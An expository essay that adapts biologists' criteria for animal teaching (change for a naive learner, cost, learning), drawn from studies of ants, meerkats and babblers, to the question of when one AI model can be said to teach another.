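# Criteria for recognising when one AI system is teaching another

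## How biologists tell teaching from other social learning

Biologists define teaching as behaviour that has the function of helping another individual learn. This is narrower than influence, because a young animal can learn a great deal from elders that do nothing for its sake. For a long time, most biologists assumed that animals learned from one another only in this way. Similarly, AI developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, which changes the trained model, sometimes in ways they did not plan. Yet the model that wrote the text may have written it exactly as it would have for any user, without doing anything for the other model's benefit. It is not obvious what more it would have to do to count as teaching. Biologists have argued over the animal version of this problem for more than thirty years, and their tests are definite enough to use as a starting point for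 AI systems.

Discussing the AI cases requires a few terms from machine learning. A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers, determine how probable each next piece is, and developers set them in stages. During pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of text in an enormous collection, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to bring its predictions closer to the actual text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose such as answering questions or writing code. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a person, an automatic check or another model. The text in a model's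 input, which may include messages from other models, can also change its behaviour without any training.

In distillation, developers train a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" model, or the probabilities behind those outputs. These names refer to roles in training, so they apply even if the teacher produced its outputs a year earlier for paying customers, when nobody planned to train a student on them. A model can therefore be called a teacher without teaching anything, and a claim that it teaches needs separate evidence.

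### Three criteria an observer can check

Early definitions of animal teaching were modelled on schoolteachers and stressed the tutor's intention to educate. Because animals' intentions are hard to establish, these definitions largely limited teaching to humans. Caro and Hauser (1992), in *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?*, proposed a test based only on behaviour and its effects, which Hoppitt, Brown and colleagues (2008) quote in full in *Lessons from animal teaching*. An animal teaches if it "modifies its behaviour only in the presence of a naïve observer"; if doing so has some cost, or at least no immediate benefit, for the animal; and if the observer, as a result, gains knowledge or a skill earlier in life, faster or more efficiently than it otherwise would, or that it would not otherwise learn at all.

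To count as a teacher, an animal must change its behaviour for the learner, which excludes animals that carry on as usual while others watch. Young songbirds learn their songs by listening to adult males, but Leadbeater, Raine and Chittka (2006) point out in *Ants and the Meaning of Teaching* that the adult would sing whether or not the youngsters were there, so he is not teaching them. To apply the criterion, an observer has to compare the behaviour of the same animal, or of comparable animals, with and without a naive companion, because the young bird's learning alone does not show that the adult taught it.

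The cost criterion is meant to exclude behaviour that benefits the performer in some other way. When a female cowbird hears a song she prefers, she flicks her wings, and the male then sings that song more often. Her response shapes his repertoire, but it is part of courtship, so biologists can explain it without assuming that its function is to teach him. If a behaviour has a cost and brings the performer no immediate benefit, such an alternative is harder to find, and the learner's progress becomes a plausible explanation.

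Natural selection would have removed teaching if teachers never gained from it. Hoppitt and colleagues treat teaching as a form of altruism and apply Hamilton's rule, the standard condition for the evolution of help between relatives. Teaching can evolve through kinship when c < br, where c is the fitness the teacher loses, b is the fitness the pupil gains and r is how closely the two are related. The pupil's gain has to exclude the benefit of anything it would have learned anyway, alone or by watching. This explains why the list of animal teachers includes ants and bees but not chimpanzees. A young chimpanzee feeds beside its mother for a long time and is very good at learning from what it sees, so teaching would add little. Teaching helps a meerkat pup more because foraging adults eat scorpions too fast for it to learn much by watching. The chimpanzee's absence from the list is less certain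 than it was in 2008. In *The cultural evolution of teaching*, Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023) cite reports of teaching in chimpanzees, which they describe as controversial. Teachers can also gain directly, since adults who bring the young to independence sooner can stop feeding them sooner.

The learning criterion excludes signals that produce a response but no learning. An ant that meets an intruder releases an alarm chemical and its nest-mates react, but the reaction is largely hard-wired and the nest-mates know no more afterwards than before. The criterion also requires an observer to show that the teacher's behaviour changed how fast the pupil improved, because young animals get better at most things as they grow.

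Caro and Hauser deliberately did not require the teacher to be sensitive to the pupil's changing skill or to have any idea of what the pupil thinks or knows, though earlier writers had taken both conditions for granted. They reasoned that natural selection could favour guided instruction that lacked both. In 1992 they had only two compelling candidates, cheetahs and domestic cats, whose mothers bring prey back to their young instead of eating it immediately, and neither case met all the criteria beyond dispute.

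### Passive and active forms of the same learning

Teaching is a form of social learning, which Whiten and Rutz (2025), in *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, define broadly as learning from others instead of through one's own efforts alone. Social learning ranges from the simple case of having one's attention drawn to a place to copying a procedure with nested steps. In the basic experiment, researchers show some animals a demonstrator performing a new behaviour, show others nothing, and compare how many in each group acquire it. A difference establishes that the watchers learned from the demonstrator, but not whether the demonstrator did anything to help.

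Biologists call the information that an animal's ordinary behaviour provides to others "inadvertent social information". A guppy that swims to a feeding spot, for example, provides it to any guppy that follows. The matching term for AI systems is "passive leakage", in which a model learns from behaviour or outputs that were not produced to help it learn.

Before 2008, biologists usually listed teaching alongside imitation and other kinds of social learning, as one more way for information to pass between animals. Hoppitt and colleagues objected that terms like "imitation" describe what happens in the learner, while "teaching" describes what the demonstrator does. Any given kind of learning can therefore occur with either a passive or an active demonstrator, and they drew up a table that pairs the two forms for five kinds of learning.

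| Kind of social learning | Passive form | Active form |
|---|---|---|
| Local enhancement: one animal draws another to a place, where it learns something | Naive guppies follow informed guppies to food | An ant that knows the way to food slows down so that a naive nest-mate can keep up |
| Opportunity providing: one animal's activity gives another a chance to practise that it would rarely get otherwise | Black rat pups steal half-stripped pine cones from their mothers | Adult meerkats give pups dead, disabled or intact scorpions according to the pups' age |

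Black rats in Israel live on pine seeds, which they reach by stripping the scales from the cone. Pups learn the technique if they are raised by a mother or foster mother who strips cones, but adult rats without that upbringing do not work it out. Experimenters found that these adults could learn it when given a series of cones, each with fewer scales already removed than the last. Pups apparently get a similar series by stealing their mother's partly eaten cones. From the pup's side this looks much like schooling, but the graded series is a by-product of the mother's feeding.

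Meerkat pups also get graded exercises, but in their case the adults do the grading. Hoppitt and colleagues connect the difference to the consequences of a mistake. A rat pup that steals a cone beyond its ability loses very little, while a meerkat pup that meets an intact scorpion too early may lose the prey or get stung. Because the passive and active forms of a process would be identical from the learner's perspective, as they note, evidence about the sender has to come from observing the sender.

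They also clarify that "inadvertent" means only that the demonstrator's behaviour is not an adaptation for passing on knowledge or skills. It does not imply that the active form requires intention. They argue that active forms evolve from passive ones through small changes in the demonstrator that exploit a way of learning the pupil already has. They would therefore not expect meerkats to teach by imitation, for instance, because no one has found imitation in carnivores.

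### What teaching is and how to detect it

Hoppitt and colleagues distinguish two definitions of teaching. Conceptually, teaching is behaviour that evolved to transmit knowledge and skills to others. Operationally, it is any behaviour that passes Caro and Hauser's test. The test can miss behaviour that fits the conceptual definition, and it can accept behaviour that doesn't.

The three criteria wrongly classify parental feeding as teaching. Birds and mammals bring food only to their young, so their behaviour changes in the presence of naive individuals. They give up time and food to do it. The young often come to prefer what their parents brought, so they learn. But parents would feed their young even if the young learned nothing, because unfed young die, so the dietary lesson is a by-product. Hoppitt and colleagues therefore add a condition for behaviour that would benefit the performer's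 own fitness, including the fitness it gains through relatives, whether or not the pupil learned. For such behaviour, they want evidence that selection has modified it to promote learning.

This is the function condition. A behaviour's function is the effect that selection favoured it for, as opposed to its other effects. For a model, the nearest counterpart of natural selection is training, so the function of its behaviour is the effect that training favoured it for. A model trained to give users good answers may also produce excellent material for a student, but the student's gain would be a side effect, like the dietary lesson in the feeding case.

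Feedback from the learner is one kind of evidence that a behaviour has a teaching function, though its absence does not rule one out. Ants leading a nest-mate to food run on quickly only after the follower taps them, and the researchers who studied them proposed making such two-way adjustment a requirement for teaching. Leadbeater and colleagues think this requirement is unnecessary, because feedback makes teaching more efficient but lower-quality teaching can happen without it. Hoppitt and colleagues hold a similar view. Evidence from meerkats supports it, since adults choose which scorpion to bring largely by the sound of the pups' begging and do not directly assess how well a pup hunts.

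Feedback doesn't quite prove teaching either, as the domestic hen shows. Hens call and peck at the ground to draw chicks to food. *Influences of Maternal Care on Chicken Welfare* describes an experiment in which Nicol and Pope offered hens two coloured foods, one made unpalatable with quinine, and trained the chicks to favour particular colours. The hens called more intensely when they saw chicks eating the unpalatable food. This is a strong form of feedback because the hen is responding to the pupil's error. But a call that draws a chick away from bad food protects it immediately, even if the chick remembers nothing the next day. Hoppitt and colleagues list this as a possible alternative benefit, and they rate the evidence on cost and on learning as weak. The hen's response therefore doesn't establish that her display evolved to change the chick's later behaviour.

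Caro and Hauser's definition also misses real cases of teaching. Selection may reshape a behaviour that already benefits the performer if the behaviour also helps the young to learn. Teaching is then part of its function, but the cost criterion rejects it because the performer still benefits immediately. Hoppitt and colleagues think such cases could be numerous. Human teaching includes obvious examples. In some weaving apprenticeships, the boy does menial work for the master before the master sits beside him at the loom and demonstrates patterns for him to copy. *Evidence for Teaching in an Australian Songbird* raises the reasonable question of what proportion of human teaching could satisfy the definition.

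Byrne and Rapaport argued in a 2011 commentary that Caro and Hauser's definition was overly restrictive, and Thornton and McAuliffe defended the functional approach in their 2012 reply, *Teaching can teach us a lot*. Caro and Hauser had deliberately made the definition strict to keep false reports of teaching rare, at a time when many biologists doubted that animals taught at all. A test that strict will also reject real cases of teaching, so failing the cost criterion is weak evidence that no teaching occurred.

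The condition "only in the presence of a naïve observer" is also a problem if taken literally. A honeybee that has found food returns to the hive and performs the waggle dance, which encodes the direction and distance of the food. Other bees follow the dance, learn the location and fly there. Dancing delays the dancer's next trip and brings her more competition at the food. But honeybees sometimes dance with no audience, which appears to fail the first criterion. Hoppitt and colleagues still rate the dance a strong case of teaching. They argue that it happens only in a setting where other workers would reliably see it, so it functions just as it would if it depended on an audience.

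Food nourishes a chick whether or not the chick learns anything, but a honeybee's dance gets other bees to the flowers only if they learn the way from it, so it is hard to see what else the dance could be for. This evidence of function makes it safe to apply the looser reading of the criterion to honeybees. Without such evidence, the looser reading would count too many behaviours as teaching, since many animals, including singing males, habitually do things where the young can see or hear them. The looser reading matters for AI because a model that writes training data usually has no student present. The relevant contrast is between settings where a model's outputs will reach a learner and settings where they will not.

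### Intention, pedagogy and telling

Many psychologists reject the biologists' definition and define teaching as behaviour intended to help another learn. Kline (2015) sets out their argument in *How to learn about teaching*. A teacher has to notice that a pupil lacks something, work out what it is, and set the lesson at the right difficulty. Kruger and Tomasello hold that each of these steps needs theory of mind, the capacity to represent what others know, believe and want. Strauss and colleagues add that a teacher must recognise when knowledge is missing, incomplete or distorted, and have some notion of how people learn.

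Developmental evidence fits the intention-based definition, since children who do better on theory-of-mind tests also teach more or use more effective methods. Brandl and colleagues review studies in which children taught another child a game and then judged whether the other had learned it. Three-year-olds tended to treat the lesson as proof ("I know that he learnt it because I taught him!"), while four- and five-year-olds looked at how the pupil played. The intention-based definition also better matches how people ordinarily talk about failed teaching. A patient explanation from which the pupil learns nothing still counts as teaching under that definition, but not under Caro and Hauser's, which requires the pupil to learn something.

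*Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* raises a related but more serious objection, which is that people often teach in ways that neither genetic nor cultural selection has ever tested. They do so because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that it will help. A definition based on evolved function therefore has trouble covering a demonstration that someone invents on the spot for a puzzled friend. The same problem arises if an AI system can plan around its expected effect on a student, because its behaviour might be aimed at the student's learning even if training never rewarded that behaviour.

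Functionalists have good answers to most of these objections. The correlation in children suggests that understanding minds improves teaching, but it does not show that teaching requires it. Kline argues that representing an intention to teach has no adaptive value in itself, since only the resulting behaviour can help anyone. If some animals regularly help others learn without a human-like theory of mind, the interesting question is which problems theory of mind helps teachers to solve. Brandl and colleagues are interested in human psychology but still choose the functional definition, treating mindreading as one of several components of human teaching. They say that people use mindreading to teach, but that it did not evolve for teaching, and that even its proponents do not claim it did. Improvised lessons are the hardest case for functionalists. A purely historical notion of function would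 exclude what a teacher expects its behaviour to achieve, which is relevant when an observer can establish it.

Csibra and Gergely (2009), in *Natural pedagogy*, also define teaching narrowly, but on different grounds. They propose that human communication is specially adapted for passing on general knowledge, which applies to new objects and occasions, such as "tigers are always dangerous" rather than "there is a tiger behind you". Adults mark a lesson with signals such as eye contact, and infants treat what follows as something to generalise. In one study, toddlers watched an experimenter make a toy mouse hop across a table into a house. They tended to put the mouse in the house and ignore the hopping. When the experimenter first told them that the mouse lived in the house, they copied the hopping more often, apparently because they already knew the destination and so took the hopping to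 be what they were being taught. In other experiments, eighteen-month-olds watched a person display a feeling about an object. They expected other people to share the feeling if the person had addressed the display to them, and otherwise took it as that person's private taste.

Csibra and Gergely's account also considers the learner's side. A learner can draw different lessons from the same demonstration depending on whether it takes the demonstration as addressed to it, a factor missing from Caro and Hauser's criteria. Csibra and Gergely do not require conscious intention or theory of mind, and they accept that meerkats satisfy the conventional criteria. But they claim that no known animal uses communication to transmit general knowledge about kinds of thing. Csibra (2007), in *Teachers in the wild*, had already argued that the animal cases meet a strict definition of teaching but could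 not carry cultural knowledge from one individual to another. That may well be right, but it only distinguishes human teaching from other teaching. Hoppitt and colleagues use the infant research to argue that if human teaching relies so heavily on subtle cues, it seems somewhat closer to what animals do than lectures and textbooks would suggest.

Leadbeater and colleagues suggest reserving the word "teaching" for passing on skills, concepts, rules and strategies, and treating the passing on of facts as telling. Giving a friend the address of a good restaurant would be telling. So would giving a child the answer to a mathematics problem, whereas showing the child how to work it out would be teaching. Their reason, which has some force, is that a fact solves a problem in one context while a skill solves problems in many. Under their proposal, ants that guide a nest-mate to food and bees that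 dance are telling rather than teaching.

Hoppitt and colleagues reply that either much of human teaching would have to move into the other category or animals would face a stricter standard than people. Leadbeater and colleagues themselves mention the history teacher who gives the date of a war. The boundary is also hard to find in practice, because an animal that learns where some food is may learn from the same episode a general rule, that food of that type is good to eat. The distinction is more useful for describing what passed between two parties than for deciding whether to call it teaching.

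Kline thinks much of this disagreement comes from researchers using the word "teaching" while asking different questions. Besides the psychologists and biologists, it involves anthropologists who take the Western classroom as their standard and report that teaching is nearly absent elsewhere. Lancy and Grove count just three examples of explicit, explanatory teaching by adults in the literature on non-Western societies. By that standard, a Warao father who corrects his son's hand on the adze as they build a canoe is not teaching. Kline keeps the biologists' conception, "behavior that evolved to facilitate learning in others", and sorts types of teaching by the obstacle each removes for the learner. In Fiji, where Kline did fieldwork, a four-year-old seemed to know how to draw water from a well but lacked the strength. His uncle supplied the strength so that the boy could practise, although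 the job took far longer and spilled much more water than if the man had done it alone.

In this scheme the cost criterion becomes one piece of evidence among several. An immediate benefit to the teacher suggests another explanation for the behaviour but does not rule out teaching, because a behaviour can evolve for more than one reason. Teaching may be hardest to identify when the teacher does almost nothing. Fijian women who are cooking let children put their hands in the bowls and grab the mixing tools, and will stop work while the children do this. In Kline's observations, people tolerated every such physical intrusion by a child, even though their society permits hitting children. This tolerance could be a way of letting children learn, or the ordinary indulgence that many species show their young. To tell the two apart, Kline proposes checking whether tolerance increases in the situations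 and activities where the child has the most to learn.

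## How teaching was tested in ants, meerkats and babblers

Observers could test Kline's proposal for Fijian kitchens, and biologists had already run tests of that kind on animals. They usually take three studies, published between 2006 and 2008, as the strongest evidence that any species besides humans teaches. These studied an ant, the meerkat and a bird called the pied babbler. *Food-Offering Calls in Wild Golden Lion Tamarins (Leontopithecus rosalia)* adds a fourth species, the superb fairy-wren, whose females call to their eggs and whose hatchlings beg with a "password" they learned before hatching. Each of the three older studies has a different weakness.

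### Ants that wait for a tap

The rock ant *Temnothorax albipennis* lives in small colonies and recruits nest-mates one at a time, whereas many ants summon crowds along a scent trail. A worker that has found food or a new nest site goes home and gives off a short-range scent, and one nest-mate follows her out, touching her legs and abdomen with its antennae. Every so often the follower breaks off and walks in a loop, apparently to look at landmarks. The leader stands still until the follower returns and taps her. Biologists call this tandem running.

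*Teaching in tandem-running ants* (Franks and Richardson, 2006) analysed how a leading ant and her follower adjust to each other. When the gap between them grew too wide, the leader slowed down and the follower sped up, and when it grew too narrow they did the opposite. An ant that knows the way does not slow down like this when she travels alone, so the leader's behaviour meets the first criterion. Leading also takes her longer, because she covers the distance nearly four times faster alone. Live Science's *Ant School* reports that ants took 201 seconds on average to reach the food with a leader, against 310 without one.

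According to the University of Bristol's *Nature* paper (2006), a leader ant whose follower has been removed will continue the run if an experimenter taps her with a hair at least twice a second. She therefore responds to the rate of tapping, which normally comes from a nest-mate that is keeping up, and has no separate way to check whether the nest-mate has memorised anything. Richardson, Houston and Franks later found that a leader's investment in a run also depends on the time she has already spent on it, the quality of the destination and the follower's speed.

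The ant study's weakest evidence was for learning by followers. The 109 seconds they save don't show that they learned the route, since a taxi passenger also reaches a strange address sooner than someone searching on foot and may remember nothing of the way. To meet the third criterion, the pupil must retain something. In 2006 the evidence for that was indirect. Followers generally went home by a straighter, faster path than their leaders had taken before the run, and they often became leaders themselves. Hoppitt and colleagues rated the study strong on the first two criteria but only moderate on learning, because nobody had yet shown that followers found the food faster than naive ants on later visits.

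Comparing tandem running with carrying supports the view that tandem running has a teaching function. A worker sometimes carries a nest-mate to the food, which is about three times faster than a tandem run. The passenger rides upside down and facing backwards, and does not learn the way. If the leader needed only another worker to haul food home, carrying would be better every time. The extra time a tandem run takes is hard to explain unless it matters that the follower learns the route.

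The same explanation fits how related *Leptothorax* ants move to a new nest. They begin with tandem runs, and more ants carry others as more workers learn the route. Once enough workers have gathered at the new site, tandem running stops and the ants carry everyone who is left. By then, few of the remaining workers would benefit from learning the route.

Later experiments supplied much of the missing evidence on learning. Sasaki, Danczak and colleagues (2020), in *Route learning during tandem running in the rock ant Temnothorax albipennis*, marked individual ants and traced their paths. When followers later returned to the food alone, their routes resembled those their own leaders had shown them more than those of other tandem runs. Their routes home showed no such resemblance, perhaps because landmarks look different from the other side. Routes improved when ants repeated them, but not when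 ants passed them on. *Social learning of navigational routes in tandem running acorn ants (Temnothorax nylanderi)* reports that, in this related species, followers who became leaders used the same route in 90% of their runs, and ants given longer tandem runs needed less time on later trips.

*Robotic communication with ants*, by Franks, Podesta and colleagues, directly compared ants that were led with ants that were carried. The leader was a pin tipped with scent glands and mounted on a motorised gantry. An operator with a joystick could slow it almost to a stop whenever the ant behind it paused. Of 47 ants that followed the pin, 38 found their way home within half an hour, against 17 of 30 that the experimenters had carried. The odds of getting home were roughly three times higher for the followers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.03 to 10.3, so it only just excludes no difference.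 The two groups were also treated differently in other ways. The experimenters carried the ants with forceps, which may have stressed them, and gave only the pin's followers a new nest to explore before they turned for home. The matched routes in Sasaki and colleagues' study are better evidence that followers learn.

### Meerkats and the sound of a begging pup

A meerkat pup can't find or handle much of its own food for its first three months. It follows the foraging group and begs, and older animals, parents or not, bring it prey. Thornton and McAuliffe (2006), in *Teaching in Wild Meerkats*, drew on more than 2,000 hours of observation over 22 months in the Kalahari, with animals that had grown used to people standing among them. A meerkat normally eats what it catches on the spot. With young pups in the group, it often kills the prey first, or bites the sting off a scorpion, and then carries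 it to a pup. As the pups grow, more of the prey arrives intact. The science journalist Susan Milius reports that in over 2,000 deliveries, 65 percent of the items were alive for the youngest pups and almost 90 percent for the oldest. (Disabled prey counts as alive.)

The adult meerkat then stays to watch the pup. It nudges prey that the pup ignores and disables the prey further if the pup is struggling. When prey escapes, the adult brings it back about a quarter of the time, according to Science News Explores' *Feeding School for Meerkats*.

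The evidence that adult meerkats use pups' begging calls to judge whether to bring live or dead prey comes from a playback experiment by Thornton and McAuliffe. Pups' calls change with age, and adults often catch and prepare prey where they can hear the pups but the pups can't see them. When the researchers played old pups' calls to groups with young pups, the adults began bringing live prey that the pups were too young to handle. Adults in groups with old pups brought more dead prey after hearing young pups' calls. Madden, Kunc and colleagues (2009), in *Why do meerkat pups stop begging?*, found that adults resumed feeding pups when they heard begging in groups where it had naturally stopped.

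A meerkat pup's calls normally change with age as its skill improves, so adults that respond to the calls usually give it prey suited to its skill. When recordings broke the link between calls and age, adults gave pups unsuitable prey. Adults do respond to how a pup is coping once the prey is on the ground, but a well-graded series of lessons is still poor evidence that the teacher has measured the pupil's ability.

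On cost, biologists distinguish four overlapping kinds:

- time that the teacher could have spent on something else;
- lost investment, such as prey that escapes from the pupil;
- danger to the teacher or the pupil;
- energy.

Ant leaders mainly lose time by teaching. Adult meerkats also lose time, because supervising a pup takes much longer than killing the prey with a single bite, and they sometimes lose the meal. But a meerkat may eat hundreds of small items a day, and researchers found that this kind of provisioning had no effect on the adults' weight. A small loss is roughly what one would expect of a behaviour that natural selection has kept.

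To test whether pups learn from handling live prey, the researchers gave some pups four live, stingless scorpions a day for three days, and gave their siblings dead scorpions or the same weight of hard-boiled egg. Afterwards, every pup that had practised on live scorpions subdued a new one, while two-thirds of the egg-fed pups let theirs escape. Comparing siblings controlled for improvement that comes merely from growing. The experiment shows that practice with live prey works but not, strictly, that the adults' deliveries do. This gap doesn't seem serious, because pups very rarely find mobile prey themselves, so nearly all such practice must come from adults. Tim Caro, who had helped write the criteria, agreed that the study met them.

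Adult meerkats give live prey even to young pups that regularly lose it. This is evidence against the one remaining rival explanation, that adults hand over live prey to save themselves the trouble of killing it. If that were the reason, they should do it only for older pups that are likely to catch and kill the prey, because prey that escapes is wasted.

The finding that meerkats teach applies to one behaviour, handing scorpions to pups, and can't be extended to everything else adults do around the young. When researchers trained adults to get food from an experimental apparatus, those adults were more likely to block young onlookers than older ones from approaching it.

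### Babblers and the purr call

Pied babblers also live in groups in the Kalahari and rear their chicks together. An adult bringing food to the nest often flutters its wings and gives a soft purr. Raihani and Ridley argued in 2008 that the adults are conditioning the chicks to associate the sound with food. The benefit comes after the young leave the nest. Adults keep using the call, and the fledglings now approach it, so an adult can draw them to food or away from a predator. Raihani and Ridley had already described this use of the call in *Adult vocalizations during provisioning*.

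Meeting the first criterion is little evidence of teaching here. Anything an adult does while feeding nestlings happens only when there are nestlings, so the purr would meet the criterion whatever its function. The evidence has to come from the other two criteria and from ruling out rival explanations.

The disadvantage to the teacher is the energy it uses to purr. Discover Wildlife's *Can animals teach?* says the babblers that purred the most gained the least weight. This is a correlation, though Hoppitt and colleagues count it as strong evidence. The call may also attract predators to the nest, but nobody has been able to measure this because people so rarely see a predator strike.

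The learning experiment is the neatest of the three. Nestlings do not normally respond to the purr until they are 13 days old. Raihani and Ridley played recordings of it at some nests during feeding visits on days 9 to 11, and those chicks responded by day 11. Other chicks heard the same recordings on the same days, but between feeds, and did not respond early. Both groups heard extra purring, but only the first heard it paired with food, so the difference is due to the pairing rather than to familiarity with the sound.

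One rival explanation is that the purr makes chicks beg and so speeds up feeding. If so, adults should purr before they deliver food, and most often when the chicks are very young and slow to notice them. Raihani and Ridley found that the purr accompanies the food, that adults start using it a week before the chicks begin to beg in response, and that they purr more as the chicks grow. (Hoppitt and colleagues describe the call as coming before the food, which would fit this explanation better, but the week in which it has no visible effect still counts against it.) The other rival explanation is that a purring adult is advertising its help to the rest of the group, to gain prestige or to be allowed to stay in the territory. An advertisement should be as useful on day 5 as on day 15, so the rate of purring should stay constant, but it rises as the chicks grow.

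Babblers also call less when calling is a greater burden to them. In dry spells, low-ranking birds, which are typically younger and worse at finding food, purred at a smaller proportion of feeds, while dominant birds' calling did not change. Hoppitt and colleagues still left open whether calling at the nest has some further function. That doubt applies more strongly to babblers than to ants, because babblers have no equivalent of the ants' carrying to compare calling with.

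### Candidates that failed and candidates still open

The test is useful partly because several plausible candidates have failed it, including another meerkat behaviour. A helper sometimes lets a pup take food straight from its mouth instead of dropping it on the ground. In 1963 the zoologist R. F. Ewer suggested that this entices pups to try unfamiliar foods, which would make it teaching. Teaching should put the helper at some disadvantage, so young helpers, which are still growing and can spare the least, should do it least. They do give away less live prey than older helpers and spend less time watching pups handle it. Yet they use mouth-to-mouth feeding disproportionately often, and there is no clear sign that they save it for new foods. It seems to be a low-effort way to get food into a pup.

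Galef, Whiskin and Dewar reasoned in 2005 that teaching is most likely where teacher and pupil are close kin, the teacher loses little by teaching and the pupil gains a lot. A mother Norway rat that sampled unknown food to find out whether it was safe for her pups would meet these conditions. The mothers did not do this, although the pups would have benefited, so even a learner's great need for a lesson is not evidence that anyone provides it.

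The evidence for teaching in golden lion tamarins is less clear. Morell (2015), in *Do Animals Teach?*, describes a mother in Brazil that reached into a hollow branch, gave the call that normally precedes handing over food, and then moved aside so that her infant could pull out a frog. But these calls may serve only to get the young fed. Tamarin parents are also just as likely to offer their young a food that is new to the whole family as one the parents already know, which is unexpected if the purpose is to teach the young what is safe.

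Cheetah mothers appear to teach their cubs to hunt, but it hasn't been shown that the cubs learn from it. A mother catches a newborn gazelle, releases it in front of her cubs, lets them knock it about for around ten minutes, and then strangles it herself. Later she brings them adult prey, which they often lose. A family that loses a gazelle may not eat again for days, and hungrier mothers are less likely to release live prey. Caro, who watched cheetahs for two decades, detected relatively little improvement in the cubs' hunting over the ten months after they first met live prey, and could not show that practice had produced it. Cheetah mothers therefore don't yet meet Caro's own definition of teaching. Most claims of teaching lack strong evidence that the pupil learns, which is the third criterion. When Thornton and Raihani reviewed 60 studies in 2008, they found such evidence in only four.

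### Designs worth borrowing

When researchers compare behaviour with and without a learner, they can easily compare the wrong animals. Parents tend to be older than non-parents, so a difference between the two groups may reflect age. It is best to follow the same individuals through periods with and without young, and next best to match individuals by age. If the teaching is supposed to progress, as it does in meerkats, the observer also needs records of the same teachers over time.

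Experimenters can fake signals of the learner's state, as with the hair and the recorded calls, to find out what the sender is responding to. An adult meerkat could in principle have responded to a pup's size, its clumsiness or the date, and researchers could distinguish these only by changing one cue while leaving the pups as they were. This method alone cannot show that the behaviour functions as teaching, since a parent that merely feeds its young will also respond to a recorded cry.

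An experimenter can test the third criterion by withholding instruction or adding it. Caro withheld it in a 1980 experiment on domestic cats, in which kittens that met live prey with their mothers present grew into better hunters than kittens that met prey alone. However, a young animal kept from its elders may do badly because of stress or poor development rather than a lack of teaching. This objection is weaker for an AI model than for a kitten. Adding instruction, or starting it early, avoids the problem, and both the meerkat and babbler studies did this. The method works only if the experimenter has correctly identified which part of the teacher's behaviour matters, and it needs a control as closely matched as the purrs between feeds in the babbler study.

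Without an experiment, an observer can only find correlations. Macaque infants gain motor skills sooner if their mothers often break contact with them and signal to them from a distance, but nobody knows whether the mothers' behaviour is the cause. Controlling statistically for food supply and the condition of teacher and pupil helps somewhat. Even with these controls, a study can miss real teaching when several adults share the work, because one adult may make up for another's neglect, so that the pupils of good and bad teachers end up equally skilled.

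The most transferable practice in this research is writing down what each rival function predicts before looking at the data. Much of the evidence on function came from details outside the three criteria, such as which helpers do the feeding and how the rate of calling changes from week to week. These details are easy to record, and they can rule out an explanation, as they did for mouth-to-mouth feeding in meerkats, without anyone having to establish what the animal intends.

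## How the criteria can be tested on AI systems

AI researchers have borrowed the biologists' idea of teaching. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for AI systems that work well with others, describes teaching as an advanced form of social learning in which capable agents "modify their behaviour in order to elicit better learning from their students". This covers the change in behaviour for the learner, the learning and, through the words "in order to", the function. It leaves out the criterion of cost and gives no way to test whether a given system fits the description. To build such tests, an experimenter has to decide whose behaviour to test, which field biologists can usually take for granted.

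### Choosing the actor

When a language model writes a lesson, at least three candidates could count as the teacher: the model with its parameters fixed, the model together with the training loop that updates it, or the developer who runs both.

The verdict can depend on which candidate the experimenter treats as the teacher. Suppose a developer collects a thousand answers that a fixed model wrote for ordinary users, chooses the fifty clearest and fine-tunes a student on them. The model didn't write the answers for the student, so it fails the first criterion. The developer spent time choosing the data for the student's sake, so if the student learns faster as a result, the developer has a good claim to be teaching. If the developer instead uses a training loop that rewards the model whenever a student improves, the model and loop together adjust their output to help students, even if the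 model at any one moment writes the same way for everybody.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent only if it would behave differently when its actions had different effects. They propose this as a test of whether a system is trying to influence something or only happens to. A thermostat fails the test, because if someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would go on switching it exactly as before. But designers who knew about the alteration would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues say that for most systems produced by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the frozen system generally is not.

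By that standard, a fixed model that writes clear explanations isn't trying to help students if it would write the same explanations for students who were only confused by them, though the loop that trained it might be. But a fixed language model can read about a change and respond to it. If the model reads that the student can't follow algebra and switches to worked numerical examples, it has adapted in the relevant sense, at least to changes that somebody can describe to it.

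A developer can also write the adaptation into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's text. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes an assistant whose system prompt tells it to give novices step-by-step directions without jargon and to give experts short, specialised answers. Its answers to the two audiences should differ. If the difference disappeared when the developer deleted the instructions, the adaptation to the learner would be more the developer's work than the model's.

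Biologists credit meerkats with teaching even though most of the adaptation came from natural selection rather than from the individual animal. It seems fair to treat a fixed model the same way. Researchers would then run the behavioural tests on the fixed model, with and without the developer's instructions, and examine the training loop for evidence of the behaviour's function.

### Change for the learner

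A language model gives varying answers to the same input, so a single pair of answers can't show that it changed its behaviour for a learner. Testing the first criterion therefore means comparing distributions of outputs. The experimenter keeps the question fixed, varies only the audience (a novice, an expert or nobody) and collects many answers in each setting. A simple measure is the average distance between answers from two different settings, minus the average distance between answers from the same setting. A result well above zero means that the audience affected the output. The expert setting is needed because a model might write more carefully for any reader, and not specifically for naive learners.

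Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, ran a test close to this one. They took 75 scenarios from a program that teaches children to solve equations. Each scenario included information such as the steps the child had got right, the child's mistakes, and the skills the problem required. They removed one kind of information at a time, asked three models for tutoring advice, and converted the advice into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. Across the fifteen combinations of model and missing information, the only significant change was in Llama 3 70B's advice when the prompt left out the child's mistakes (p = 0.035). Even that result is weak evidence, because fifteen independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one such result by chance more than half the time.

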